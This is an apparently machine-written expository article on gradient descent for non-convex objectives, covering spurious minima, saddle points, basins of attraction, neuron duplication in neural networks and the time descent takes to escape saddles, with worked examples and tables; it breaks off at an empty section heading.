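# Gradient descent on non-convex objectives: local minima, saddle points and global optimisation methods

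## Gradient descent, minima and saddle points

Gradient descent is an iterative method for finding inputs that make a function small. The function is called the *objective* (or the *loss*, when it measures a model's error), and its inputs are the *parameters*. From a starting point, the method computes the direction in which the objective falls fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed it in 1847, and Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro laid the basis of its noisy form, stochastic gradient descent, in 1951. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues note in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) that these two simple algorithms still dominate machine learning.

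Each step of gradient descent depends only on the slope at the current point. If the objective has several valleys, descent can settle in one that is not the lowest, because the slope is zero at the bottom of every valley.

Write f for the objective and xₜ for the parameters after t steps. The update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η∇f(xₜ).

Here ∇f is the *gradient*, the vector of partial derivatives of f, one for each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, which is why the update has a minus sign. The positive number η is the *step size*, or learning rate. With a single parameter, the gradient is the ordinary derivative f′.

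Gradient descent is appealing largely because automatic differentiation can compute a gradient with roughly the same amount of computation as evaluating the function once, however many parameters there are. On smooth and strongly convex objectives with P parameters, the best methods that can only evaluate the function need about P times as many queries as gradient-based methods (Blondel and Roulet, 2024, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*).

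### An objective with two valleys

A function of one variable is enough to show the problem:

f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + x.

Without its last term, the function is symmetric, with two equally deep valleys at x = −1 and x = 1. Adding x lowers the left valley and raises the right one. The derivative f′(x) = 4x³ − 4x + 1 is zero at three points.

| Stationary point | x | f(x) | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
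| Global minimum | −1.107 | −2.056 | 10.71 |
| Local maximum | 0.270 | 0.130 | −3.13 |
| Spurious local minimum | 0.838 | −0.073 | 4.42 |

A *stationary point* is a point where the gradient is zero, so the update does not change x. A *local minimum* is a point whose value is no higher than any other within some small distance, and a *global minimum* has the lowest value anywhere. A local minimum is *spurious* if its value is higher than the global minimum. In the example, the spurious minimum at x = 0.838 is about 1.98 higher than the global one. A point must climb 0.203 to leave the right valley over the ridge at x = 0.270, and 2.186 to leave the left valley.

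With several parameters, the second derivative becomes a matrix, the *Hessian*, whose eigenvalues give the curvature of the objective along a set of perpendicular directions. A stationary point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive and a local maximum if all are negative. If some are positive and some negative, it is a *saddle point*, where the objective rises in some directions and falls in others. If some eigenvalues are zero, the Hessian may not determine which type the point is. For example, x⁴, −x⁴ and x³ all have zero first and second derivatives at the origin, but x⁴ has a minimum there, −x⁴ has a maximum, and x³ has neither.

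The difficulty disappears for *convex* objectives. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. When the function is differentiable, this amounts to every tangent lying on or below the graph, so that

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) for all x and y.

A differentiable convex function satisfies f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀ(y − x) for all x and y. When ∇f(x) = 0, this becomes f(y) ≥ f(x) for every y, so any stationary point is a global minimum. This guarantee does not extend to *non-convex* objectives such as f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + x, whose second derivative, 12x² − 4, is negative for x between about −0.577 and 0.577. The training losses of neural networks are also non-convex, so the guarantee does not cover them either.

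### The descent guarantee

How much can theory promise without convexity? The standard result needs one assumption, that the gradient does not change too abruptly. An objective is *smooth* with constant L if moving a distance d changes the gradient by at most Ld. For a twice-differentiable function this means that no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds L in absolute value. The curve then never rises above a parabola fitted at the current point:

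f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

Put the gradient descent update in place of y and the bound becomes the descent lemma, which Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, state in this form:

f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖².

The bracket is positive exactly when η is below 2/L. Any such step lowers the objective unless the gradient is zero. Setting η = 1/L gives the largest guaranteed drop, ‖∇f(xₜ)‖²/(2L).

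The rest is bookkeeping. Let f* be the lowest value the objective can approach. Over a whole run the objective cannot fall by more than f(x₀) − f*, so the guaranteed drops cannot add up to more than that either. After N steps with η = 1/L, therefore,

smallest ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² so far ≤ 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/N.

Gradient descent needs at most 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/ε² steps to reduce the gradient's length to a tolerance ε. The number of parameters, which can be in the millions, does not appear in this bound. The bound applies to the visited point with the smallest gradient, which may not be the last. Jin and colleagues note that an optimiser can find this point by checking the gradient at every step.

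Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* that no first-order method, meaning one that works from gradients, can improve on 1/ε² under this assumption alone. If the Hessian also changes at a limited rate, the lower bound for deterministic first-order methods drops to ε^(−12/7), and even for arbitrarily smooth functions it does not go below ε^(−8/5). For convex functions, an accelerated version of gradient descent needs only 1/ε steps, up to a logarithmic factor.

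More important is what the guarantee leaves out. It concerns the size of the gradient and nothing else, so it delivers an approximate stationary point of unknown rank, which may be the global minimum, a spurious one, a saddle or even a maximum. Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization*, give an example with two parameters:

f(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁² + ½x₂⁴ − ½x₂².

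Gradient descent started at (1, 0) moves along the x₁ axis and converges to the origin, because the partial derivative with respect to x₂ is zero everywhere on that axis. The origin is a saddle point, since the Hessian there has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The minima are at x₂ ≈ ±0.707, with value −0.125, and this run never reaches them. This failure requires a start exactly on the axis, and a slight displacement off it is enough for descent to leave the saddle eventually.

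Gradient descent cannot escape a spurious local minimum in the same way, because every nearby point is at least as high. Finding the global minimum of a general non-convex objective is NP-hard, so theorists have settled for the tractable goal of finding stationary points.

### Descent from either side of the ridge

The two-valley function also shows how loose the guarantee can be. Its curvature, 12x² − 4, grows without limit, so no single L works on the whole line. The argument still holds, because Danilova and colleagues require smoothness only at points where the function is no higher than at the start, and even a bound that holds wherever the run goes is enough. For x between −√2 and √2 the curvature never exceeds 20, and with a step of η = 1/20 = 0.05, any run that starts in this interval stays there.

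Here are two runs with that step, one from x = 0, just left of the ridge, and one from x = 0.5, to its right.

| Steps | x (start 0) | f(x) | x (start 0.5) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.063 |
| 1 | −0.050 | −0.055 | 0.525 | 0.050 |
| 2 | −0.110 | −0.134 | 0.551 | 0.036 |
| 5 | −0.366 | −0.617 | 0.631 | −0.007 |
| 10 | −0.946 | −1.935 | 0.745 | −0.057 |
| 20 | −1.107 | −2.056 | 0.828 | −0.073 |

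At x = 0 the derivative is 1, so a single step moves x by −0.05 × 1 to −0.05. At x = 0.5 the derivative is −0.5, so a step moves x by +0.025 to 0.525. Both runs lower the objective at every step, consistent with the lemma, and both start slowly because the objective is almost flat near the ridge. The left run then takes larger steps as the slope steepens.

For ε = 0.1, the formula allows about 8,200 steps for the run from 0 and about 8,500 for the run from 0.5, but the runs need only 15 and 17. Worst-case bounds are often this pessimistic, so they are not forecasts of how many steps a run will take. Both runs satisfy the guarantee equally well, although one ends almost 2 units higher than the other. Nothing computed along the run from 0.5 reveals this difference.

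### Basins of attraction

A minimum's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which descent ends at that minimum. With a step of 0.05, every start in [−2, 2] to the left of 0.270 leads to the global minimum, and every start to the right leads to the spurious one. A start exactly at the maximum stays there. The left part covers 2.270 of the interval's length of 4, so about 57% of starts drawn uniformly from [−2, 2] end at the global minimum.

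The percentage of starting points that reach the global minimum depends on the interval they are drawn from as well as on the function. It falls to about 13% if they are drawn from [0, 2]. It also depends on the step size, since a long enough step can jump the ridge. With η = 0.1, a run from x = 2 lands at −0.5 and goes on to the global minimum, while a run from x = −2 lands at 0.3, just past the ridge, and ends at the spurious minimum. At this step size, all starts above about 1.72 cross to the left and only those very close to −2 cross to the right, so the share that reaches the global minimum rises to about 63%. With η = 0.2, the run from x = 2 goes to −3, then 16, then roughly −3,250, and diverges.

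For this reason Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, include the step size in their definition of a basin. They study the objective ½(u·v − y)², which is minimised when the inner product of the vectors u and v equals a target number y, and derive the exact step size at which convergence fails for almost every starting point. Below that threshold, descent reaches a global minimum. At the threshold, the outcome becomes chaotic, and one starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to global minima with arbitrarily large parameters, and others that lead to the saddle at the origin. Adding a penalty on the size of u and v makes the boundary between converging and diverging starting points a fractal. Their experiments find similar sensitivity in deep neural networks trained on real data. So the assumption that descent ends in the valley where it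 starts holds for small steps but can fail badly for large ones.

The descent lemma's guarantee holds only for small enough steps, and neural network training does not keep to them. In full-gradient training, the largest Hessian eigenvalue typically climbs to 2/η, where the guarantee fails, and then hovers there, a regime called the *edge of stability*. According to Regis and Chewi, the loss first falls steadily, then the gradient spikes and fluctuates as the eigenvalue reaches the threshold, and finally the parameters oscillate regularly along the direction of greatest curvature while the loss still falls on average. They attribute the stability to the higher-order terms of the loss. As the oscillation widens, it reaches regions of lower curvature, which stops it from growing further. On a pure quadratic, which has no such terms, descent would diverge at the same step size.

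### Noisy gradients

In machine learning the objective is an average of errors over data. The *population loss* is the average over the whole distribution the data come from, and the *empirical loss* is the average over a finite sample. Computing the exact gradient of the empirical loss can take a lot of computation because it requires a pass through every example. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) instead uses the gradient on a few randomly chosen examples, a *mini-batch*, at each step. On average, this estimate equals the exact gradient, and if the examples are drawn independently, its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size.

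For smooth convex objectives, Blondel and Roulet give a bound in which SGD with a constant step size approaches the minimum only up to an error proportional to the step size times the variance of the gradient noise. Optimisers commonly shrink the step during training to reduce that error.

On non-convex objectives, the worst-case number of steps needed to reach a gradient of length ε is of order 1/ε² with exact gradients and 1/ε⁴ with noisy estimates. Making the target gradient ten times smaller therefore multiplies the count by 100 with exact gradients and by 10,000 with noisy ones. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved that no algorithm can improve on the 1/ε⁴ order in the worst case if it has only unbiased gradient estimates with bounded variance. With either kind of gradient, the result is an approximate stationary point,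 which may be near a saddle point or a local minimum that is not global.

Practitioners rarely use the plain update on large models. They add momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next, and rescale the steps parameter by parameter, as the Adam optimiser does. AdamW, a descendant of Adam, was the default for nearly a decade, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and developers have since used a newer method, Muon, to train large language models such as GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. These methods change the direction and length of each step, but they still use only gradients at the points they visit.

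## What adding a parameter does to an objective

"Adding a parameter" can mean adding a *coefficient*, such as the weight on a penalty term, which the user sets and descent leaves fixed. It can also mean adding a *variable*, such as a weight of an extra neuron in a network, which descent adjusts along with the others. A coefficient changes the shape of the objective but not the set of points it is defined on. A variable adds a new direction to move in, and a point that was a local minimum may have a way down in that direction.

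### Changing a coefficient

Give the last term of the two-valley function an adjustable coefficient a:

fₐ(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + ax.

The function used so far has a = 1. The right-hand minimum stops being global as soon as a exceeds 0, but it disappears only at a much larger value.

| a | Right-hand minimum at x | Objective there | Height of the ridge above it | Excess over the global minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
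| 0 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.930 | −0.517 | 0.548 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.838 | −0.073 | 0.203 | 1.983 |
| 1.5 | 0.651 | 0.309 | 0.004 | 2.930 |
| 1.540 | 0.577 | 0.333 | 0 | 3.000 |

As a rises, the spurious minimum and the ridge move towards each other, and they meet where the slope and the curvature are both zero. The curvature 12x² − 4 is zero at x = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. Putting this x into 4x³ − 4x + a = 0 gives a = 8/(3√3) ≈ 1.540, and beyond that value only the left valley exists. The gap in value between the spurious minimum and the global one is largest just before the spurious minimum disappears, when the ridge that keeps descent from reaching the global minimum is only a few thousandths high.

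Suppose someone raises a slowly from −2 and lets descent settle after every change. At a = −2 the only minimum is at x ≈ 1.19. The run follows this minimum past a = 0, where it stops being global, until a reaches 1.540. There the valley vanishes and the run slides to x ≈ −1.155, lowering the objective by 3 units, from 0.333 to −2.667. If a is then lowered, the run stays in the left valley until a = −1.540, by symmetry, even though the right valley is the lower one once a falls below 0. Between a = −1.540 and a = 1.540, where descent rests therefore depends on the history of a as well as its current value, an effect physicists call *hysteresis*.

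The same holds with many parameters. If all the Hessian's eigenvalues at a minimum are positive, a small change in a coefficient moves the minimum slightly but doesn't remove it. In the example, the position shifts at a rate of −1/fₐ″(x) per unit of a. This rate is about −0.23 at a = 1, and its magnitude grows without limit as the curvature approaches zero. A minimum can disappear only if an eigenvalue falls to zero or the minimum moves off to infinity.

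A penalty weight works in this way too. With a = 1, adding λx² to the original function flattens the right valley, and at λ = 0.5 the spurious minimum merges with the ridge at x = 0.5. The only remaining minimum is at x = −1, where the original function is −2, slightly above its lowest value of −2.056. Setting λ back to zero then lets descent continue to x = −1.107, which is why some search methods change the objective gradually. But this penalty helps only because it is centred at x = 0. Replacing it with ½(x − 1)² makes the two valleys equally deep, and any heavier weight makes the right-hand valley the global minimum of the penalised objective.

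### Adding a variable

If descent can also adjust a second variable y, and the new objective F(x, y) equals the old one at y = 0, then the global minimum cannot get worse, because every old point is still available at its old value. A particular run can still end at a higher value than it would have without y.

The old spurious minimum is now the point (0.838, 0). If F has a nonzero slope in y there, the point is no longer stationary and descent leaves it immediately. If the slope is zero, there are three possible outcomes, usually determined by the curvature in y.

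Adding a parameter to an objective can leave a local minimum in place. In F(x, y) = f(x) + y², the curvature in y is 2 everywhere, so gradient descent shrinks y to zero while x moves exactly as it would on f alone.

It can become a strict saddle, a stationary point with negative curvature in some direction, from which the way down leads to the global minimum. Take

F(x, y) = (x² + y²)² − 2(x² + y²) + x.

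Its two partial derivatives are 4x(x² + y² − 1) + 1 and 4y(x² + y² − 1). The second is zero if y = 0 or x² + y² = 1, but on that circle the first equals 1, so all stationary points lie on the x axis, at the three old positions. The curvature in y there is 4(x² − 1), which is −1.19 at the old spurious minimum, −3.71 at the old maximum and 0.90 at the global minimum, so the global minimum is now the only local minimum. The two valleys were cross-sections of one ring-shaped trough that slopes down from right to left, and the new variable lets descent go round the ridge. As in the earlier two-parameter example, a run that starts exactly on the x axis never leaves it, so one that starts to the right of the ridge still ends at 0.838.

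Or the minimum can become a strict saddle that leads to another spurious minimum. This happens in

F(x, y) = x⁴ − 2x² + x + y⁴ − (x − ½)y².

The curvature in y at y = 0 is 1 − 2x, which is −0.68 at the old spurious minimum, so descent can leave it. Away from y = 0, the slope in y is zero only where y² = (x − ½)/2. Substituting this into the slope in x gives 4x³ − 4.5x + 1.25 = 0, whose only root above ½ is x ≈ 0.877, with y ≈ ±0.434. Both points are local minima with value −0.105. A run that escapes the old minimum, where the value is −0.073, lowers the objective by about 0.03 and then stops, still 1.95 above the global minimum.

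| Objective with the added variable | Curvature in y at (0.838, 0) | Where a run displaced from there ends | Objective at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) + y² | 2 | (0.838, 0) | −0.073 |
| (x² + y²)² − 2(x² + y²) + x | −1.19 | (−1.107, 0) | −2.056 |
| f(x) + y⁴ − (x − ½)y² | −0.68 | (0.877, ±0.434) | −0.105 |

Negative curvature at the old minimum therefore means only that the point is no longer a minimum. Where descent goes next depends on the rest of the objective.

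An extra variable can also complicate an easy objective. The function (w − 1)² is convex. Writing w as a product uv gives (uv − 1)², which equals the old function when v = 1. Its gradient is zero along the curve uv = 1, where every point is a global minimum, and at the origin, where the value is 1. The Hessian at the origin has zeros on the diagonal and −2 off it, so its eigenvalues are 2 and −2, and the origin is a strict saddle. With small steps, gradient descent converges to the saddle if it starts on the line u = −v, and to the curve if it starts anywhere else. This objective is the simplest case of the product objective for which Liang and Montúfar worked out the critical step size. A neural network's loss contains saddles of the same type because the network multiplies the weights of successive layers.

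Factoring a parameter does not remove an existing spurious minimum. If we replace x in the two-valley function with uv, the value depends only on the product, so every point on the curve uv = 0.838 is a spurious minimum.

### Duplicating a neuron

In neural networks, the natural extra variables are the weights of an added neuron. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, each hidden neuron computes v·σ(w·x) from the input x, and the network adds up the results. The vector w holds the input weights, v is the output weight, and σ is a fixed non-linear function, such as tanh, called the *activation function*.

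A neuron with input weights w and output weights v can be replaced by two copies with the same input weights and with output weights λv and (1 − λ)v. The copies add up to the original neuron for any real λ, so the network's function is unchanged. If the narrower network was at a stationary point, the wider one is too. The derivative of the loss with respect to an output weight depends only on w and the network's errors, so it is zero for both copies, as it was for the original. The derivative with respect to a copy's input weights is the original's multiplied by λ or 1 − λ, which is also zero. One stationary point of the narrow network therefore becomes a line of stationary points, all with the same loss. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved this and worked out which points on the line are minima.

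The answer comes from pulling the copies apart. Move their input weights to w + (1 − λ)δ and w − λδ. The first-order effects cancel, and to second order the loss changes by

½ λ(1 − λ) δᵀAδ, with A = v Σᵢ eᵢ σ″(w·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over the training examples, and eᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output (for squared error, the prediction minus the target). The separation δ corresponds to y in the two-variable examples, and the sign of its curvature depends on both A and λ. If the narrow network was at a local minimum with a positive definite Hessian, the line looks like this:

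| Eigenvalues of A | λ between 0 and 1 | λ below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | Local minima | Saddles |
| All negative | Saddles | Local minima |
| Both signs | Saddles | Saddles |

At λ = 0 and λ = 1, the curvature along δ is zero. Both points are degenerate saddles, with no negative curvature to move descent away from them.

Even the global minimum of the narrow network can become a spurious minimum of the wider one, because the wider network may fit the data better. Fukumizu and Amari built an example with one input, no biases (constant terms inside the neurons) and the logistic activation function. They drew 100 inputs and set the targets to 2σ(x) − σ(4x) plus slight noise, which two neurons can fit almost exactly. The best single neuron had v = 0.984 and w = 0.475, which gave A = 1.910. They duplicated it with λ = ½ and found that the loss was higher at all of the million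 random nearby points they tested.

In a second test, with two inputs and three tanh neurons, A often had eigenvalues of both signs, but for some data sets and starting points they all had the same sign. When training started near one of the resulting minima and used one example at a time, the error stayed almost flat for about 50,000 passes through the data, then fell steeply. Fukumizu and Amari attribute the plateau to noise in the single-example updates, which moves the parameters at random along the flat segment of minima until they reach the part of the line that consists of saddles and escape.

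Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, show that the result extends to any number of copies when a neuron is split at a local minimum with non-zero loss, for squared error, one output and a twice-differentiable activation function. If all the eigenvalues of A are positive, the split point is a local minimum exactly when every copy has a positive share of the output weight. If all are negative, the split point is a local minimum exactly when one copy has a positive share and all the others have negative shares. Every other split gives a saddle, and so does every split when A has eigenvalues of both signs. The exception is a neuron whose output on the data does not change at all when its weights change slightly, because duplicating it gives only local minima.

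If the narrow network is at a saddle, every split is also a saddle, as Ding and colleagues prove. The wide network can reproduce any small change in the narrow one, including those that lower the loss. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) had already shown, in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, that adding neurons in this way cannot turn a saddle into a minimum.

They also studied how duplicating a neuron affects global minima. Swapping two hidden neurons does not change a network's function. If a network needs at least r hidden neurons to reach zero loss, and the solution with r neurons is unique up to such swaps, then the r-neuron network has r! separate global minima. Adding one neuron joins them into a single connected set. This set consists of 12 flat pieces when two neurons are needed and three are present, and of 60 when three are needed and four are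 present. Şimşek and colleagues likewise counted the flat sets of stationary points inherited from networks that are too small. These sets outnumber the pieces of the global minimum when the network has only a few more neurons than it needs, but there are fewer of them than pieces when it has many more.

### Several outputs and kinked activations

In a network with several outputs, each copy has a vector of output weights, so the copies can separate in more ways. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) examines the curvature when the copies' input and output weights both move apart. Separating the output weights alone has zero curvature, but a cross term, a matrix F, links it to separating the input weights. A symmetric matrix with a zero on its diagonal and a non-zero entry in the same row always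 has a negative eigenvalue. For smooth activations, every split with non-zero shares is therefore a saddle if F is not zero and the counterpart of A has eigenvalues of one sign, or if that counterpart has eigenvalues of both signs.

This route is not available in a network with one output, because F is then the derivative of the loss with respect to the input weights, divided by v, and that derivative is zero at a stationary point. Duplicated minima are therefore a more serious problem for networks with one output than for those with several.

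The most common activation function in the theory of these landscapes is the *ReLU*, max(0, t), which is linear on each side of a kink at zero. It is easy to add a ReLU neuron that doesn't reduce the loss. If the new neuron's input weights make it output zero on every training example, small changes to its weights have no effect on the loss. Fukumizu and colleagues show that any minimum of the narrow network then remains a minimum of the wide one.

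Duplicating a ReLU neuron is subtler because σ″, and therefore A, is zero away from the kink. Fukumizu and colleagues found that duplication gives saddles if no training input falls on the neuron's kink and F is not zero. F is zero when the network has one output, so their theorem doesn't cover that case. For one output, Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024) prove in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* that duplication preserves a local minimum, however the output weight is divided among the copies, as long as the loss has no slope in any direction that turns the neuron's input weights. If the loss slopes upward in some such direction, which requires a training input on the kink, the point remains a minimum only when every copy has a positive share of the output weight.

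Training can produce these redundant neurons without deliberate duplication. Wu and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 50 hidden neurons on five data points, starting from weights with a standard deviation of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The neurons that responded to the data gathered mostly around two directions, and the rest output zero on every example. The extra neurons therefore didn't help, and after 500,000 steps the run had settled at a local minimum with positive loss. With the same initial directions and a larger standard deviation of 8.75 × 10⁻⁴, the neurons formed four groups and the loss reached zero.

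### How often the extra neurons help

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025), Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues trained networks with one to five hidden neurons on a two-input regression task. Without biases, between 10% and 30% of random starts ended on a stable segment of the duplication line, with at least two neurons sharing the same input weights. With biases, almost all the stable segments vanished. A likely reason is that A has one row for every input weight, so each bias or extra input adds an eigenvalue whose sign must match the rest for the segment to be stable.

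Next to the saddle lines, however, Martinelli and colleagues found long channels in which the loss keeps falling extremely slowly. Inside a channel, the input weights of two neurons converge while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. In one experiment, they started a network with four hidden neurons at a minimum of a three-neuron network with one neuron duplicated. Pushing the parameters off the saddle line in one direction led to an ordinary local minimum, and pushing them in the other direction led into a channel, where the new minimum appears to lie at infinity. A substantial fraction of runs from standard random starts also ended in channels on every task tested, at losses similar to those of ordinary minima. Channels are easy to mistake for flat minima because the parameters barely move.

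New stationary points can also appear at finite distances. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe how adding neurons to a ReLU network turns isolated stationary points into connected sets and often creates many new isolated ones. Deeper networks have the same problem. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) extends Fukumizu and Amari's construction of spurious minima to them.

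Some spurious minima persist at any width. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) study the *teacher-student setting*, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another of known size. Their teacher has two inputs and three ReLU neurons with output weight 1, whose input weights point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. They prove that when the inputs are normally distributed, the population loss has a spurious local minimum for every student with three or more neurons. To extend the result beyond three neurons, they split one student neuron into copies that share its direction. The loss curves upwards when the copies separate, so the minimum remains. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) simulate students one or two neurons wider than the teacher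 and find that the extra neurons do help for other teachers.

A different extra variable removes the minimum that width cannot. It is a *linear skip*, a vector b of learned weights that adds b·x directly to the output. ReLU splits into an even part and a linear part, max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2, and with normally distributed inputs the loss splits in the same way. Let S be the sum of the student neurons' input weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight, and T the same sum for the teacher. Without a skip, Zimmermann and colleagues show, the loss is

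L_even + ⅛‖S − T‖²,

where L_even is the loss of the same networks with |z|/2 as the activation function. With a skip for the student, the second term becomes ½‖b − ½(T − S)‖².

This example involves both meanings of adding a parameter. The plain loss is another objective plus a penalty with a fixed coefficient of ⅛. The penalty is zero when the student matches the teacher, so it does not move the global minimum, but it can keep the student at a spurious one. The skip adds a new variable, b, and setting b = 0 recovers the plain loss. At b = 0 the slope with respect to b is ½(S − T), so unless the two sums are equal, the old spurious minimum is no longer stationary and gradient descent moves away from it immediately.

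Zimmermann and colleagues prove that with the skip, every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss. The result requires a teacher with positive output weights and input weight vectors that lie in one plane, and a student at least as wide as the teacher. They conjecture that the planar condition is unnecessary. The effect of a learned skip on spurious minima in networks with more than one hidden layer is still an open question.

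## Saddle points and the time descent spends near them

Turning a spurious minimum into a saddle point gives gradient descent a way down, but the descent may be slow. The gradient is zero at the saddle and small nearby, so the steps there are small too. The delay depends on how close the run passes to the saddle and how sharply the objective curves downwards there. These delays matter most if, as many researchers argue, saddle points far outnumber spurious minima in objectives with many parameters.

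### Leaving a single saddle

The objective (x² − y²)/2 has a strict saddle at the origin, with curvature 1 in x and −1 in y. Its gradient is (x, −y), so with a step of 0.1 each update multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.1. A run from (1, 10⁻⁶) first heads almost straight for the saddle. After 66 steps it is near (0.001, 0.0005), and the gradient is about 900 times smaller than at the start. The run might look converged from the gradient alone, but y keeps growing and reaches 1 after 145 steps. Starting ten times closer to the x axis adds only 24 steps. A run that starts exactly on the axis never leaves it.

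If the downward curvature is −γ, the offset from the axis grows by a factor of 1 + ηγ per step, so it takes ln(1/y₀)/ln(1 + ηγ) steps to grow from y₀ to 1. The ring-shaped objective of the previous section has curvature −1.19 at the old spurious minimum. With a step size of 0.05, a run displaced from that point by 10⁻⁶ needs about 200 steps to get 0.1 away from the x axis.

These times are short because they are logarithmic, which depends on the negative curvature. The objective x²/2 − y⁴/4 also has a saddle at the origin, but it is degenerate because the curvature in y is zero there. With a step size of 0.1, each update changes y to y + 0.1y³, so the growth factor is 1 + 0.1y², which is almost 1 when y is small. The table gives the number of steps until y reaches 1.

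| Term in y | From y = 0.1 | From y = 0.01 | From y = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −y²/2 (strict) | 25 | 49 | 145 |
| −y⁴/4 (degenerate) | about 500 | about 50,000 | about 5 × 10¹² |
| −y⁶/6 (degenerate) | about 25,000 | about 2.5 × 10⁸ | about 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Starting from y = 0.01, gradient descent takes 50,000 steps to escape the quartic saddle, about 1,000 times as many as the strict one. It spends three-quarters of those steps moving y from 0.01 to 0.02.

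### Random starts and strict saddles

Gradient descent on (x² − y²)/2 converges to the saddle only from starting points on the x axis. This line has zero area, so gradient descent from a point drawn at random from any region of the plane has probability zero of converging to the saddle. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proves the same for strict saddles in general. The theorem assumes a twice continuously differentiable objective that is smooth with constant L, a constant step size below 1/L, and a starting point drawn from a distribution with a density.

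The proof starts near a strict saddle, where the points from which descent stays nearby all lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, because any component along a direction of negative curvature grows. This surface has zero volume. A run that converges to the saddle must eventually enter the surface, so its starting point reaches the surface after some number of steps k. When the step size is below 1/L, the update is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, so the set of points that reach the surface after k steps also has zero volume. The union of these sets over all k still has zero volume, and it contains every starting point from which descent converges to the saddle.

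This does not guarantee that the run reaches a local minimum, since it might go off to infinity or stop at a degenerate saddle. Lee and colleagues show that the run converges to a local minimum if all the saddles are strict and the run converges. It does converge, for instance, when it stays bounded and the objective is analytic (locally equal to its Taylor series). The restriction on the step size also matters. They warn that methods that search along the gradient for the exact best step can still get stuck at saddles.

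The 2016 result covered only countably many saddles, which excludes the lines of saddles that appear when a neuron is duplicated. It also needed one curvature bound L for the whole space, which the two-valley function does not have. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, removed the first restriction and relaxed the second, requiring bounded curvature only on an open convex set that descent never leaves. They also point out that too large a step makes the minima repel descent. On the two-valley function, the global minimum stops attracting nearby runs at a step size of 0.187 and the spurious minimum at 0.452, so between those values only the spurious minimum can attract them.

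*First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the argument beyond plain gradient descent to block coordinate descent, which updates one group of parameters at a time, and to the proximal point method, mirror descent and descent on curved surfaces.

### Exponential delay through a chain of saddles

All these results concern the limit of infinitely many steps. Descent stays near the saddle of (x² − y²)/2 for 1,000 steps only if its initial offset in y is about 10⁻⁴² or less, and an ordinary random start would not produce an offset that small. But passing earlier saddles can leave a run with such an offset at a later one. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs an objective where this happens repeatedly.

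At the first saddle of the chain, the objective curves downwards in x₁ and upwards in all the other coordinates, so x₁ grows while the rest shrink. Once x₁ is large enough, the run enters the neighbourhood of a second saddle, where the way down is along x₂, which is now tiny. At the third saddle the way down is along x₃, which shrank near both earlier saddles.

With the earlier growth factor of 1.1 and shrinkage factor of 0.9, undoing one step of shrinkage takes about 1.1 steps of growth, so each saddle multiplies the total time so far by at least 2.1. If the run leaves the first saddle after 10 steps, it leaves the tenth after at least 8,000 and the twentieth after about 14 million. In general, each saddle multiplies the time by at least (L + γ)/γ, where L measures the upward curvature at the saddles and γ the downward curvature.

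Du and colleagues join the quadratic pieces with smooth polynomials to form an objective with d parameters and a chain of d saddles, then reflect it in every axis, which gives 2ᵈ equivalent minima. If the starting point is drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, gradient descent with any step size up to 1/L, where L is now the smoothness constant, stays at least a fixed distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. This happens even though the bounds on the objective and its derivatives grow only polynomially in d. The result extends to Gaussian starts and many others. In experiments with 5 and 10 parameters, the time spent at each successive saddle grew at the predicted rate.

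How much this matters in practice is unclear. The minima in the construction lie outside the region of the random starts. Du and colleagues left open whether the delay persists when the minima lie inside that region, but expected that it would. They also note that gradient descent provably stays away from saddles on some structured problems, such as computing matrix square roots. Zuo (2020), in *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2*, gives a function of only two parameters on which descent needs exponential time.

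### Adding noise

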